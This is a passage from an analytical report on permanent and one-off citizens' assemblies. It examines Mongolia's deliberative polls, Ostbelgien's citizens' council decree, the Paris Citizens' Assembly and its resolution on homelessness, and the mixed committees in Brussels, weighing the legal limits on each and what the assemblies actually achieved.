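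The office surveyed 1,570 randomly selected people from all 21 provinces and the nine districts of the capital. It then randomly chose 795 of them to deliberate in the parliament building on 14 and 15 February 2023. The event followed the 2017 format, with a written explanation of all 22 questions. The council delivered 22 recommendations to parliament on 17 February.

The government's first draft, in April, would have doubled parliament from 76 members to 152, half of them from party lists. It also covered the independence of the Constitutional Court and the rules for founding parties. In May the government dropped both and kept only the change to Article 21.1, on the composition of parliament. More than 62,000 people took part in constituency discussions that month. The proposed total then fell to 126, and at the Democratic Party's suggestion, parliament settled on 78 members from districts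 and 48 from party lists. On 31 May, 66 of the 68 members present voted in favour.

Article 21.1 is not on the list in clause 5.3.3 either. If that clause sets the limits of the duty to hold a poll, the 2023 poll was voluntary. If the Law on Deliberative Polling requires a poll for every amendment, parliament complied in 2023 and probably broke the law in 2022. Under either reading, the legal duty does not explain why parliament held a poll in 2023 but not in 2022, and time and political convenience are better explanations.

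### Did the 2023 poll lead to the amendment?

Stanford CDDRL says two results provided "a clear basis for the amendment": among participants with an opinion, 82% supported a larger parliament and 71% supported a mixed electoral system. Zandanshatar also says the poll helped make the amendment possible. Odonkhuu replies that most participants opposed both frequent amendments and a complete revision, and that the authorities picked out the answers that favoured amending the constitution. He says participants responded favourably to a question about parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and officials interpreted this as a call for more members.

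The Parliament of Mongolia's *Recommendations based on the results of the “Deliberate and Resolve” Deliberative Polling* gives all 22 recommendations in English, four of which are relevant to the dispute.

- 2.1 asks parliament to pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 amendments promptly.
- 2.2 says there is no need to revise the constitution.
- 2.3 asks for better parliamentary capacity to represent citizens and for stronger representative democracy.
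- 2.4 asks for a legal environment for an electoral system that combines majority rule and proportional representation.

The text supports Odonkhuu on the size of parliament. Neither Recommendation 2.3 nor any of the other 21 mentions the number of members. As he points out, someone who wants better representation could mean more women and young people in parliament, less money in politics, or votes for citizens abroad. The briefing may have told participants that capacity meant more seats, but then it is odd that the council left the seats out of its summary, since this was the most consequential conclusion anyone could have drawn from the poll.

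Stanford's 82% is also a share of only those participants with an opinion for or against. If a fifth had no opinion, for example, the figure would be about 66% of all participants. That would still be a comfortable majority, so the wording of the question matters more than the way of counting.

The electoral system is a better case for Stanford, because recommendation 2.4 plainly asks for what parliament adopted. The recommendation does not ask for a constitutional amendment, and an ordinary statute would have been enough after the Court's ruling of June 2022. There was still good reason to amend the constitution, because ruling parties had repeatedly changed the electoral system shortly before elections. Odonkhuu himself accepts that the amendment stops them from changing the mixed system by statute. It may give less protection against the Constitutional Court, which he warns could still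 quash some of the key reforms.

Recommendation 2.2 is less damaging to the government than it first appears. Mongolian law distinguishes an amendment from a revision of the whole constitution, and the committee had added a question about complete revision. The recommendation is most likely the answer to that question, in which case changing one article does not contradict it. The published list also contains no objection to frequent amendments, though Odonkhuu may have known of a poll result to that effect from his work on the council. The closest item is 2.1, a request to finish implementing the last set of amendments. At the time of the poll, parliament had not yet passed 15 of the 30 statutes needed to implement them.

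The order of events is harder for Stanford to explain, because parliament had told the government to prepare amendments on the number of members and the electoral system about six months before the deliberations. The poll can't have put those subjects on the agenda. It may have made the mixed system easier to defend, and clear opposition from participants might have stopped it. The total of 126 members and the split between district and party-list seats did not come from the poll.

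### The reform debate of late 2026

President Ukhnaa Khurelsukh offered his resignation on 17 November 2026, and parliament accepted it two days later. He had been accused of benefiting from a government railway project while prime minister, according to ABC News' *Mongolia's lawmakers accept president's resignation following corruption accusations* (2026). Dierkes doubts that the accusations were the real reason he resigned, because such accusations were not new and he had little more than half a year left in office (*Khurelsukh Resigns as President*, 2026). Before leaving, Khurelsukh called for constitutional reform, according to Euronews' *Mongolia faces snap presidential vote as outgoing leader calls for constitutional reform* (2026).

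The speaker of parliament now holds the president's powers. Xinhua's *Mongolian parliament committee backs president's resignation request* (2026) explains this arrangement. Voters will choose a new president on 25 February 2027, as Unen.mn's *Ерөнхийлөгчийн ээлжит бус сонгуулийн санал хураалтыг ирэх хоёрдугаар сарын 25-нд явуулна* (2026) reports.

Much of the debate since then has been about a referendum. J. Bayarmaa, a member of the Parliament of Mongolia, told the news site Sonin.mn that Khurelsukh had seemed to want a referendum on the system of government. She opposes it because she thinks a presidential system would make it easier for a dictator to take over. Her interviewer also brought up a two-chamber parliament, the idea that lost half its support at the 2017 poll. Outside parliament, the lawyer Kh. Bat-Yalalt, who was organising a movement for a referendum, told the same site that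 the law lets citizens take part in change this way. By early December, there was no sign that anyone in the debate had proposed a new deliberative poll.

The most concrete step so far is a bill that members of the Parliament of Mongolia submitted on 4 December to rewrite the ordinary law on the president so that it matches the constitution. Participants in the 2023 poll had asked for this kind of follow-up, since the law on the president was among the 15 missing statutes. According to an article on Sonin.mn, the bill is unconstitutional because it would restrict former presidents from standing for election. The bill has the backing of 75 of the 126 members, which is a majority, and does not need the 95 votes that a constitutional amendment would take.

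If the reformers try to change the constitution, whether they need a poll will depend on how they draft the change. A second chamber or a presidential system would almost certainly affect at least one of the four provisions in clause 5.3.3, which would make a poll compulsory. Holding a referendum would not remove this requirement, because clause 17.2 of the procedure law says a text must meet all the law's other requirements before it goes to voters. Presenting the change as a new constitution might remove it, because the procedure law does not cover complete revisions. Clause 2.4 counts any change to the constitution's "basic structure" as a complete revision, however few articles it alters. The largest reforms could therefore be exempt from clause 5.3.3, although the broader polling law might still apply.

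The procedure law also limits who can propose constitutional amendments. The speaker may not propose any while standing in for the president. The next president may not propose changes to the powers of the presidency, and the government may not propose changes to the powers of the president or parliament. Only individual members of parliament can therefore propose a new system of government.

Under the eight-year ban, parliament cannot amend the 2019 changes to the presidency until May 2028, or the division of seats between districts and party lists until January 2032. The second restriction rules out, for now, Bayarmaa's suggestion that 60% of members should come from lists. Parliament changed the procedure law in a day in August 2022, and could lift either restriction by changing it again.

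## The permanent citizens' council in Ostbelgien

The parliament of Ostbelgien gave up more control than Mongolia's parliament, which decides when to order a national deliberative poll and writes or approves much of the agenda. Under a decree of 25 February 2019, a standing Citizens' Council of 24 residents chooses the topics for Ostbelgien's citizens' assemblies. Parliament has to answer each assembly's recommendations one by one, but it can reject them all.

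Ostbelgien is Belgium's German-speaking Community. Germany ceded the territory to Belgium after the First World War. It had 77,185 inhabitants in nine municipalities when Niessen and Reuchamps (2020) described its citizens' council model in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. Its 25-member parliament makes laws, called decrees, on matters such as health and education. Nearly all its members have another job.

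### How the decree came about

In 2017, parliament tried out a panel of 20 residents on childcare. A research institute recruited them from the telephone book and got few replies. After the first weekend, the government published a childcare plan it had already prepared, which annoyed some participants. Participants and politicians still judged the trial a success, as Niessen and Reuchamps (2019) report in *Der permanente Bürgerdialog in der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft*.

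The head of the government, Oliver Paasch, then read *Against Elections* by the historian David Van Reybrouck, which argues for choosing the members of political bodies by lot. He also met Van Reybrouck. Parliament asked the G1000, a Belgian group Van Reybrouck had co-founded, to assemble experts. Fourteen of them worked out a model over three days in July 2018.

Niessen and Reuchamps were two of the fourteen, so they write as insiders, but they are frank about the politics. The Christian democrats, then the largest party, thought a permanent institution went too far. Vivant, an anti-establishment party, thought the duties on politicians were too weak. Every member present still voted for the decree, three months before an election in which few parties would have wanted to oppose citizen participation. The public had not asked for the model or helped design it, and the press covered it far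 more outside the region than inside.

### From topic to response

The Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already sat in a citizens' assembly. Under the 2019 text, members serve for 18 months, and a third of them are replaced every six months. The first Council needed a different rule because no assembly had met yet. The six party groups in parliament each named one member, and six more were drawn by lot from the childcare panel and 12 from the general population.

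Each year, after parliament debates the government's programme, the Council meets to choose the coming topics. Under the original rules, two Council members, a party group, the government or 100 residents could propose a topic. A topic has to respect human rights. It also has to fall within the Community's powers, unless parliament's Bureau, the steering committee on which all the party groups sit, agrees to an exception. The Council then writes the exact question. It aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present if at least 16 members attend, so as few as 11 people could set the topic.

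The Council also controls much of what shapes an assembly's conclusions, because it picks the moderators, the experts and the group that compiles the documents. In Mongolia, parliament's appointees did the equivalent work.

An assembly has 25 to 50 members, balanced by sex, age, place of residence and social background. Residents aged 16 or over can take part whether or not they are Belgian, but politicians, judges and several other kinds of office-holder cannot. If an assembly fails to reach consensus after repeated attempts, it can adopt a recommendation by a four-fifths majority, provided four fifths of its members are present. An assembly of 50 would therefore need at least 32 votes. Members who disagree can attach their reasons.

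Parliament's part then has four steps.

1. A committee holds a public session at which assembly members present their recommendations and discuss them with the committee and the responsible ministers.
2. The committee, together with the ministers, writes an opinion on each recommendation, stating whether and how they will carry it out. They must give separate reasons for each refusal.
3. The committee presents this opinion at another public session and discusses it with the assembly's members.
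4. Within a year of that session, the committee meets the assembly's members in public again to review progress.

The Citizens' Council monitors what happens to the accepted recommendations, with regular reports from a permanent secretary.

This duty to respond is demanding, but the 2019 text sets no deadline for the opinion and no penalty for failing to write one. The one-year limit starts only when the committee has presented its opinion, so a hostile committee could delay the rest of the process by never finishing it. There is no sign that this has happened. Committee records of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community list a presentation of the seventh assembly's recommendations on 17 December 2025, and the parliament held its session on the committees' opinion 11 weeks later, on 4 March 2026.

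Members of both bodies receive travel costs and an attendance fee, which was 64 euros in 2019 and doubles for meetings of more than four hours. The permanent secretary is on parliament's staff. Parliament's secretary general appoints this person, but the Council supervises their work and can give them instructions.

The secretary drafts an annual budget, the Council adopts it, and the Bureau must approve it. Parliament made 90,000 euros available in 2019, a little over one euro per inhabitant. Unlike Michigan's constitution, the decree guarantees no minimum funding, so a later majority could defund the dialogue without repealing the decree.

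### Why there are two bodies

In 2018, the experts debated at length whether to have one assembly or several and who should choose the topics. Niessen and Reuchamps list these questions but not the arguments that settled them. Still, some advantages of the split follow from the decree's other rules.

The rules for the lottery can only work if somebody has settled the topic before the draw. The Council can add selection criteria to suit a topic, and it can exclude people with an unusually strong personal interest in it. The notes that accompanied the decree give the example of the head of a road-building company in an assembly on road building. A group that chose its own topic would also have to spend some of its few meetings doing so, and might well pick a subject on which its members already had firm views.

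The other main advantage is follow-up, since an assembly dissolves once it has adopted its recommendations, but carrying them out can take years. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a case study by the British foundation Carnegie UK, says that combining a permanent and a temporary body helps hold parliament and government to account.

Restricting the Council to former participants ensures that its members know how deliberation works, but the Council is probably less representative than the assemblies. The decree's rules on balance apply only to the assemblies. Council members have also volunteered twice, once for an assembly and once for the Council, so the people who frame the question are unusually willing to attend meetings.

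### What Belgian law allows

The decree's drafters believed they had gone as far as the constitution permitted, and Karl-Heinz Lambertz, a former head of the region's government, told parliament so. In *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2023), the constitutional lawyer Julian Clarenne thinks the decree may have gone slightly further.

Article 33 of the Belgian constitution allows public power to operate only as the constitution lays down, and the constitution reserves every stage of lawmaking for parliament and government. An ordinary law therefore cannot give unelected citizens the right to introduce, amend or vote on legislation. Lawyers read Article 42 as a ban on binding instructions to members of parliament, which rules out requiring them to follow an assembly's recommendations.

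The decree gives the assemblies none of these powers. It does give them procedural rights over parliament, which must debate their recommendations in public and explain its refusals. It is much less clear whether the constitution allows these rights.

The best guide is the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation. In December 2020 it reviewed a proposal from Wallonia, Belgium's mainly French-speaking region, that drew on the Ostbelgien decree. It saw no conflict with Article 33 because the citizens would have no power to decide and the text did not oblige parliament to debate their recommendations. It applied the same reasoning to a federal bill in 2022. Clarenne concludes that there are now two tests, one for decision-making power and one for procedural duties on parliament. The Ostbelgien decree passes the first but may fail the second.

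The supporters of the Ostbelgien text avoided a review by the Council of State by introducing it as a proposal from members of parliament. Clarenne cites Katrin Stangherlin, a lawyer who had been one of the 14 experts, as saying that the supporters feared an opinion that would have ended the project. French legislators had used the same procedure, a member's bill, to get around a duty to consult citizens, while in Ostbelgien it helped create such a duty.

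Clarenne treats the question as open. Parliament can still reject everything, and the citizens play no part in the procedure for passing a decree, so one can reasonably argue that the burden on parliament is marginal. He still considers the doubts serious enough to justify amending the constitution.

Clarenne is less troubled by an older objection. In 1985 the Council of State rejected non-binding popular consultations because politicians would in practice feel bound by the voice of the whole people. He replies that a few dozen residents with a list of proposals exert no such pressure. The reply is convincing, but it depends on the assemblies having little authority.

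Parliament needed a decree to give the secretary access to the population registers, because such access interferes with residents' privacy. But a decree may not be able to require parliament to deliberate and vote on a citizens' body's conclusions. The Council of State regards such a duty as a substantial change to how a parliament works, a change the German-speaking Community may lack the power to make by decree.

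On that view, the rules on responding to recommendations belong in parliament's rules of procedure, where Brussels and Wallonia put theirs. Placing the duty to respond there best protects it from legal challenge, but also makes it easiest to drop, because parliament can rewrite those rules.

| Power for a citizens' body | Position in Belgian law, on Clarenne's analysis |
| --- | --- |
| Advise parliament and present its recommendations | Allowed |
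| Receive a debate and reasons under parliament's own rules | Allowed, but parliament can change the rules |
| Receive a debate and reasons under a decree | Uncertain |
| Introduce, amend or vote on legislation | Not allowed without a constitutional amendment |
| Bind members of parliament | Not allowed without a constitutional amendment |

Clarenne's article does not cover a Mongolian-style precondition, under which parliament could not pass a decree until an assembly had met. Such a rule would presumably fail in Belgium because it would add a step to lawmaking that the constitution does not contain.

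An assembly's powers also affect who may sit in it. The Belgian constitution in principle reserves political rights for citizens. In 2022, the Council of State accepted that a seat on a federal citizens' panel was not a political right, because the panel's powers were so limited. By that logic, Ostbelgien should perhaps have excluded foreign residents once it gave its assemblies rights over parliament. Clarenne considers this excessive, given how little influence the assemblies may have. But each power added to a citizens' body makes it harder to include residents who are not citizens.

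### Eight assemblies

The dialogue has continued despite these doubts. Its eighth assembly opened in September 2026 with about 30 members, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, a report by the region's public broadcaster, BRF.

| Assembly | Topic | Recommendations and follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Conditions in health and social care | 14 recommendations |
| 2 | Inclusive education | Completed the whole procedure by 2022 |
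| 3 | Affordable and sustainable housing | 45 ideas, handed over in February 2022 |
| 4 | Digital participation | Debated in parliament |
| 5 | Integration of immigrants | Debated in parliament |
| 6 | Teaching emotional skills in schools | Submitted in November 2024, final vote in March 2026 |
| 7 | Life in old age | Opinion discussed in March 2026 |
| 8 | Land use and village centres | About 13 recommendations, handed over in November 2026 |

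Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2022) name the first two topics to complete the procedure, and the page *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022) covers the third assembly. The dates for the sixth assembly come from the online record of committee business *Ausschuss II*, kept by the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. The public will see the eighth assembly's proposals in mid-December, according to BRF's *13 Empfehlungen*. The Council is collecting topics for an assembly in autumn 2027. All residents can propose topics and vote on them until 18 December, and the Council will take the votes into account, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

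The main review of the first five years, *The Ostbelgien Model* by Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), doesn't give totals for the recommendations parliament adopted, partly adopted or refused. Carnegie UK's case study doesn't either, but it gives examples of accepted recommendations: a ban on smartphones in schools from 2025, easier access to low-income housing, and funding to attract young people into nursing and similar jobs. The case study still counts only six assemblies, so some of its details may be out of date.

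The smartphone ban is the best known of these examples, but it is doubtful evidence that the assemblies influenced policy. According to Carnegie UK, an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022 and a later group argued for a total one. Other European school systems were also banning phones by 2025 without a citizens' assembly, so Ostbelgien might well have done the same. The assembly may still have brought the ban sooner or reduced resistance to it.

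The record also includes refusals. When parliament debated the recommendations on integration, José Grommes of the largest governing party said that much of what the assembly wanted was already happening and that not every proposal could be carried out as written. BRF also quotes Mechtilde Neuens, a former participant in the dialogue who had become a member of parliament, as saying that some changes take longer than the year the procedure allows. Both wanted the government to be open about what it could not do, which is roughly the purpose of the duty to give reasons.

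Of the 1,000 residents whom the secretary invited to join the first Council, 115 (11.5%) accepted, compared with an average of about 5% for similar panels. This rate comes from a single draw for the Council, so acceptance rates for the assemblies may differ. The decree does not allow an assembly to replace members who drop out after the first session, but the review by Velghe and colleagues does not include dropout rates.

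Clarenne repeats Reuchamps's estimate that a resident has a 67% chance of being selected at some point in life. This can only refer to invitations, because one assembly of 30 people a year would provide only 2,100 seats over 70 years, enough for about 3% of the roughly 64,400 residents who were aged 16 or over in 2019. A thousand letters a year would reach about two thirds of them at least once in that time.

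Public awareness is probably modest. Eight assemblies have involved a few hundred people at most. Under the original rules, residents could put a topic forward with 100 signatures, about one in 770 inhabitants, and few proposals reached that number. Velghe and colleagues report that many participants gained a sense of belonging and of care for their community, but give no measurements of trust among the wider population.

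### The assembly on care

The assembly on care was the first to go through the procedure. In autumn 2019 the new Council asked the public for topics and published the suggestions online, where each resident could support up to three. At the end of November, the Council chose care and asked how conditions could improve for staff and the people they look after.

The assembly first met in February 2020, but the pandemic soon interrupted it, and the organisers planned to resume in September. It eventually produced 14 recommendations. The hardest subject in the exchange with politicians was dual training, which combines paid work with classes. According to BRF, a socialist member of parliament later called the handling of this disagreement an especially valuable experience.

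Some of the 14 recommendations have become policy. Care homes now have to set up a council of relatives and residents. Others were still in progress when BRF reported on them. For example, the government was planning scholarships that could tie care workers to the region.

The rule on care homes is better evidence than the scholarships that the assembly made a difference. The rule is specific and inexpensive, and the government could easily have done without it. The scholarships are harder to attribute to the assembly, because a government short of nurses had its own reasons to pay for training.

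### What parliament changed

Early assemblies often recommended things that already existed in some form, or made recommendations too vague to turn into a decree. The four-fifths rule may contribute to the vagueness, since general wording is easier for nearly everyone to accept. The organisers responded by encouraging members to explain the reasons for each recommendation, so that politicians could use the idea even if the wording was unsuitable.

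This probably makes the recommendations more useful, but it also gives politicians more room to interpret them. If a committee adopts the spirit of a recommendation but not its wording, it is hard to say whether the assembly got what it asked for.

The Citizens' Council took time to develop a healthy turnover because its members could come only from earlier assemblies, and the pandemic made attendance harder. This pool was small for the original timetable, which required replacing eight members every six months. That takes 16 people a year, more than half of an assembly of 30.

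Five years after the decree, parliament amended it with the support of every party group. Pesch, a journalist at BRF, reports that one change aligned the length of Council terms with the assemblies. Velghe and colleagues describe three other changes.

- Any resident can now propose a topic without collecting signatures.
- The decree now provides for five assemblies in each parliamentary term, or about one a year, instead of one to three a year. Staff and Council members had struggled to follow up on several sets of recommendations at once.
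- At least one topic in each term must come from the Bureau. The German version of the review, *Das Ostbelgien-Modell* by Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), makes clear that this is a requirement per term.

The last change matters most for the Council's independence. Parliament wanted advice on subjects it was already about to deal with, and politicians are more likely to use advice they have asked for. Pesch reports that the Council can still choose from three proposals. But parliament has taken back part of the power to set the agenda that made the model unusual, and one topic per term is only the minimum. Velghe and colleagues see possible benefits but advise watching how much control parliament exerts.

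The Council has gained influence in its follow-up work without any change to the law. The 2019 decree entitled it to progress reports from the secretary. It now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and its representatives attend committee sessions to explain what the assembly meant. This contact may help the recommendations more than the formal right to be given reasons when one is refused, but it depends on the goodwill of politicians, who could stop attending.

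Velghe and colleagues believe the decree has secured the dialogue beyond the next elections, because it makes the assemblies compulsory. They are the project's official scientific observers, and two of them helped design it, so they have a stake in its success. Parliament could still repeal the decree as easily as it amended it, so the agreement of all the party groups probably protects the dialogue more than the decree does.

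### What larger states can learn from it

Some parts of the model could work at least as well in a larger country. An assembly of 50 can be as balanced in a country of 60 million as in Ostbelgien, and it would cost far less per inhabitant. A national parliament also has more staff, so it might cope better with several assemblies a year.

Follow-up would be harder to copy in a larger country. Ostbelgien has one member of parliament for every 3,100 inhabitants, and a country of 60 million would need more than 19,000 members to match that. Niessen and Reuchamps list politicians' everyday contact with residents among the reasons the politicians accepted the model. This contact must also make it easier to arrange informal meetings between ministers and Council members. The lottery couldn't become a familiar part of life in a large country either. In a country with 50 million people aged 16 or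 over, a thousand letters a year would reach about one person in 700 over 70 years.

The stakes have also been low. Care, housing and emotional skills in schools matter to the people affected, but no assembly in Ostbelgien has threatened the survival of a large industry or a central policy of the governing parties. Politicians who willingly give reasons for declining a proposal on village centres might behave differently if following an assembly's advice would cost their supporters billions.

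The legal difficulties are more likely to arise in other countries. The French and German constitutions also protect members of parliament from binding instructions, so a law requiring them to follow an assembly's verdict would meet a similar objection.

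## Paris and Brussels: citizens who draft city law or sit with members of parliament

Paris and Brussels bring citizens and politicians together earlier than Ostbelgien, where politicians respond after an assembly has finished its recommendations. Members of the Paris Citizens' Assembly have worked with city officials to draft texts that the city council then voted on. In Brussels, randomly selected residents have sat on committees with members of the regional parliament. Elected politicians keep the final vote in both cities.

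### What the Council of Paris created

The Council of Paris, the city's elected council of 163 members, set up the assembly in October 2021. The draft resolution, *Délibération-cadre portant une nouvelle approche de la participation citoyenne* (Conseil de Paris, 2021), is very short. Article 1 approves the creation of the assembly, and Article 2 adopts its rules of procedure. Article 5 provides 50,000 euros for the assembly and a new council of associations to share for studies and expert advice.

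No French statute requires a city to have such an assembly, so a majority on the city council can change or abolish it. The council cannot give the assembly powers that national law reserves for elected councillors.

The assembly has 100 members. The city drew the first cohort from the electoral roll and, for members aged 16 to 18, from holders of its citizen card, the *Carte citoyenne de Paris*. According to *Paris*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign group for direct democracy, later cohorts had 80 members from the electoral roll, 15 residents from outside the European Union and five members aged 16 or 17. The lottery also takes account of gender, age, education and district.

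The first cohort served from November 2021 to March 2023, and the second from July 2023 to the summer of 2024. The third began a term of about a year in September 2024.

Drawing a balanced membership is of limited use if most members stay away. Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 25 juin 2022* (2023) records 30 members at a plenary that voted on the assembly's work programme. The assembly's *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023) records only 31 at the first cohort's last plenary, which voted on its three final texts. Under Ostbelgien's four-fifths attendance rule, neither plenary could have adopted recommendations by majority vote. The first cohort's 16-month term must have made it harder to keep people coming, and the city later shortened the term.

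### Choosing a topic and writing a text

The assembly can propose two kinds of text to the council. A *vœu* is a motion that expresses a wish, and a *délibération* is a resolution, which the council uses to make decisions. Ville de Paris' *L'Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions* (2024), a guide for prospective members, describes a resolution as a law for the city. This description is loose, because a resolution must comply with national law and the council can replace it at its next meeting.

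The assembly's texts also reach the council through the mayor's executive. The third cohort's main proposal, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), is headed as a resolution of the executive, presented in the assembly's name. The executive could therefore presumably decline to submit a text it disliked, though there is no sign that this has happened.

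Members have shared control of the agenda with the executive from the start. The first cohort spent six months exploring themes its members had ranked. The executive then turned these themes into four proposed work mandates, and the assembly voted on them. The second cohort chose one of its two subjects, "garden streets" where dense planting replaces much of the paving. The executive chose the other, how to prevent homelessness and support people living on the street, which led to the assembly's best-known text.

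### The homelessness text

The members held 16 half-day workshops on homelessness, made seven site visits and heard more than 30 witnesses, according to DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*. They received 50 euros per half day. They came up with 43 ideas and went through them in three further sessions with politicians and civil servants, who assessed whether each idea was feasible, how long it would take and whether the city was already doing something similar. The result was a resolution with 20 measures.

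Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, considers this joint drafting the main innovation of the Paris model. Politicians often dilute or misread a citizens' report after the citizens who wrote it have gone home, but in Paris they were still there to object. Some sessions ran over because people disagreed. Chwalisz helped design the assembly and advocates the method, but the argument is good.

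The drawback of joint drafting is that officials could in effect veto an idea before it reached the council, because the three groups had to agree on the wording. In Paris, 43 ideas became 20 measures after some were merged, reworded or dropped, and a resident who reads only the resolution cannot tell which ideas officials persuaded the members to drop. In Ostbelgien, by contrast, a committee that rejects a recommendation must give its reasons in public.

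According to Chwalisz, the assembly approved the text unanimously, and it went through the council's committees. The council adopted it by a show of hands on 9 July 2024. The official minutes, Conseil de Paris' *Compte rendu sommaire* (2024), list no amendments or vote count. They mark several other items that day as unanimous but not this one, so some councillors probably abstained or voted against it.

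Chwalisz describes the vote as the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. This is a little generous, since city officials helped write the text "to the comma" and it was a municipal resolution. The result is still unusual, because at most a few dozen residents had worked on the text in detail and a capital city's council adopted it as its own decision.

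### What the city carried out

The city promised to publish regular updates on each measure. The first, Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), came out a year after the vote. It is the administration's assessment of its own work, but it is specific enough to compare with what the assembly asked for.

| Measure in the resolution | What the city reported in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
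| Set up a commission in each district to follow individual homeless people | In place since September 2024; 65 meetings that year and plans for more than 200 cases |
| Bring social workers closer to people on the street | A mobile team of six, still recruiting, visiting places such as public baths and libraries |
| Strengthen legal help | Nine new advice services in 2025, for a total of 46 |
| Plan at least 3,000 new shelter places | A list of sites, with no running total |
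| Follow young people leaving care from age 17 to 25 | A short study of people who had left care a few months earlier |
| Run a massive campaign to attract landlords to a solidarity letting scheme | An action plan and a survey of 422 landlords |

The district commissions are the best evidence that the text had an effect, because they are a specific proposal and began work two months after the vote. The city also credits the assembly with the approach behind the mobile team.

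The shelter places show the limits of a city resolution. The council had only undertaken to plan the 3,000 places, and it could not have ordered them all by itself because emergency shelter in France is mainly the national government's responsibility. Two of the sites that Ville de Paris lists were due to open that summer for 80 people in families and about 50 vulnerable young people, far fewer than 3,000.

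Some of the reported progress came before the resolution. Homeless people had been able to use any of the city's three specialised reception offices since April 2024, three months before the council voted. The decision to extend a benefits advice service to every social centre came in early 2024. The assembly was already at work by then and may have encouraged these reforms, but officials more likely brought existing plans into the drafting sessions.

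Several measures are also worded in ways that make them hard to break. One asks the city to "continue" investing heavily in public housing, and another to "study" whether a new form of financial aid would be useful. The city did create a grant of up to 500 euros for people on the street, as part of its fund for young people, but it would also have complied if it had studied the idea and rejected it. Putting recommendations into a legal decision does little to bind a government if the verbs are this weak.

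The motion on garden streets set a firmer target of 100 such streets by the end of the council's term, each with at least half its surface permeable. A year later the city named six streets and a square as examples that now qualified, and said it would "tend towards" the 50%. The city had greened more than 300 streets and squares since 2020, but by a looser standard than the assembly's.

### After the 2026 elections

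By October 2025, three cohorts had produced five motions and two resolutions, according to Ville de Paris (2025). The council adopted the second resolution, on democracy in the city, in July 2025. One of its 20 measures led to a common framework for district assemblies chosen by lot, and the assembly seemed to be expanding.

Paris then elected a new council in March 2026, whose members chose Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor with 103 votes, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire, a socialist, had been first deputy to the previous mayor, Anne Hidalgo, so the assembly did not face a hostile new majority like the one that ended Madrid's Observatory.

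The new administration has used a lottery for a different body, a citizens' convention of 80 parents drawn from 1,500 volunteers. In May and June 2026, they discussed how to organise the school day and week. Their question, which Ville de Paris (2026) reproduces, included whether to keep the existing week of four and a half days. The council debated their conclusions on 15 July. The convention was a one-off, its question was set in advance, and only parents could join.

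The status of the permanent assembly is unclear. The city does not appear to have announced a fourth cohort or abolished the assembly. The programme for the July council meeting, Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de juillet 2026* (2026), covers the parents' convention at length but does not mention the assembly. The third cohort should have finished around summer 2025, so the gap is already longer than the few months between earlier cohorts.

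Chwalisz wrote that formally writing such an assembly into the city's rules could keep it going regardless of changes in government. Paris is so far a weak example. The articles of the 2021 resolution set no date by which the city must draw a new cohort, so the assembly can lapse without anyone voting to end it. Chwalisz also says the council wrote the assembly's role into its governance regulations in 2021. But a newly elected council adopts new rules of procedure, a step that was on the agenda for 15 July, so any passage about the assembly would have needed renewing.

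### Mixed committees in Brussels

In December 2019 the parliament of the Brussels region changed its rules of procedure to allow "deliberative committees", in which 15 of its members sit with 45 residents chosen by lot. The parliament of the city's French-speaking community made the same change, with 12 members and 36 residents. Residents of the region aged 16 or over can take part, whatever their nationality. Parliament can choose a topic, or residents can suggest one with 1,000 signatures, but parliament decides whether to convene the committee.

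Residents and members of parliament hear the experts and write recommendations together, but they vote separately. The residents vote first, by secret ballot, and their vote is only advisory. The members of parliament then vote in public, and their majority decides whether the committee adopts the recommendation. Eight members of parliament can therefore defeat a proposal that all 45 residents support. Members who vote against a proposal that most residents backed, or abstain on it, are expected to explain why.

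The separate votes follow from the same constitutional limits that keep Ostbelgien's assemblies advisory. They also let the public see which recommendations the two groups disagree on, whereas joint drafting in Paris tends to hide disagreement. Parliament then has six months to report on what it has done with the recommendations.

The politicians on the committee have to answer for the recommendations later, so they should be more likely to push for carrying them out. But they are also practised speakers who know the subject and the procedure, and residents may defer to them or drop an idea that a politician calls unrealistic. Careful moderation in small groups can reduce this influence. The secret ballot also helps, although the committee has already settled the wording by the time of the vote.

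The first of these committees, in 2021, considered how Brussels should introduce 5G mobile networks. The subject was more contentious than most of those in Ostbelgien, with telecoms companies opposed by residents worried about radiation. It also concerned the conditions for deploying a technology, and a group can answer that kind of question more easily with detailed recommendations than with a yes or no.

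The regional government, rather than parliament, set up a permanent climate assembly in Brussels in 2023. Each cohort has up to 100 residents chosen by lot, and some of its members help choose the next cohort's topic. The government promised to give a first response within three months and report on its progress after a year, and a small group of former members monitors whether it does. The arrangement depends on a government that can make commitments. After the regional election of June 2024, Brussels went more than a year without a new government, and caretaker ministers could answer recommendations but had little authority to start new policies.

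### Three legal instruments compared

A simple majority can repeal the Paris resolution, the Brussels rules or the Ostbelgien decree, so none of them gives much protection against politicians who openly want to end the arrangement. They differ more in what happens when politicians lose interest.

The Brussels rules govern how parliament handles a committee's recommendations after the committee has met. They do not oblige parliament to convene one, and rules of procedure cannot impose duties on the regional government. The Paris resolution declares an assembly permanent but contains no timetable, so the city could stop holding it by not sending out the next round of invitations. Ostbelgien's decree now provides for five assemblies in each parliamentary term, so its parliament would have to break or amend its own law to stop holding them. An amendment needs a public vote, so opponents would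 know the proposed text and the date of the vote and could organise against it.

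## British Columbia and South Korea: one-off bodies whose verdict had an agreed consequence

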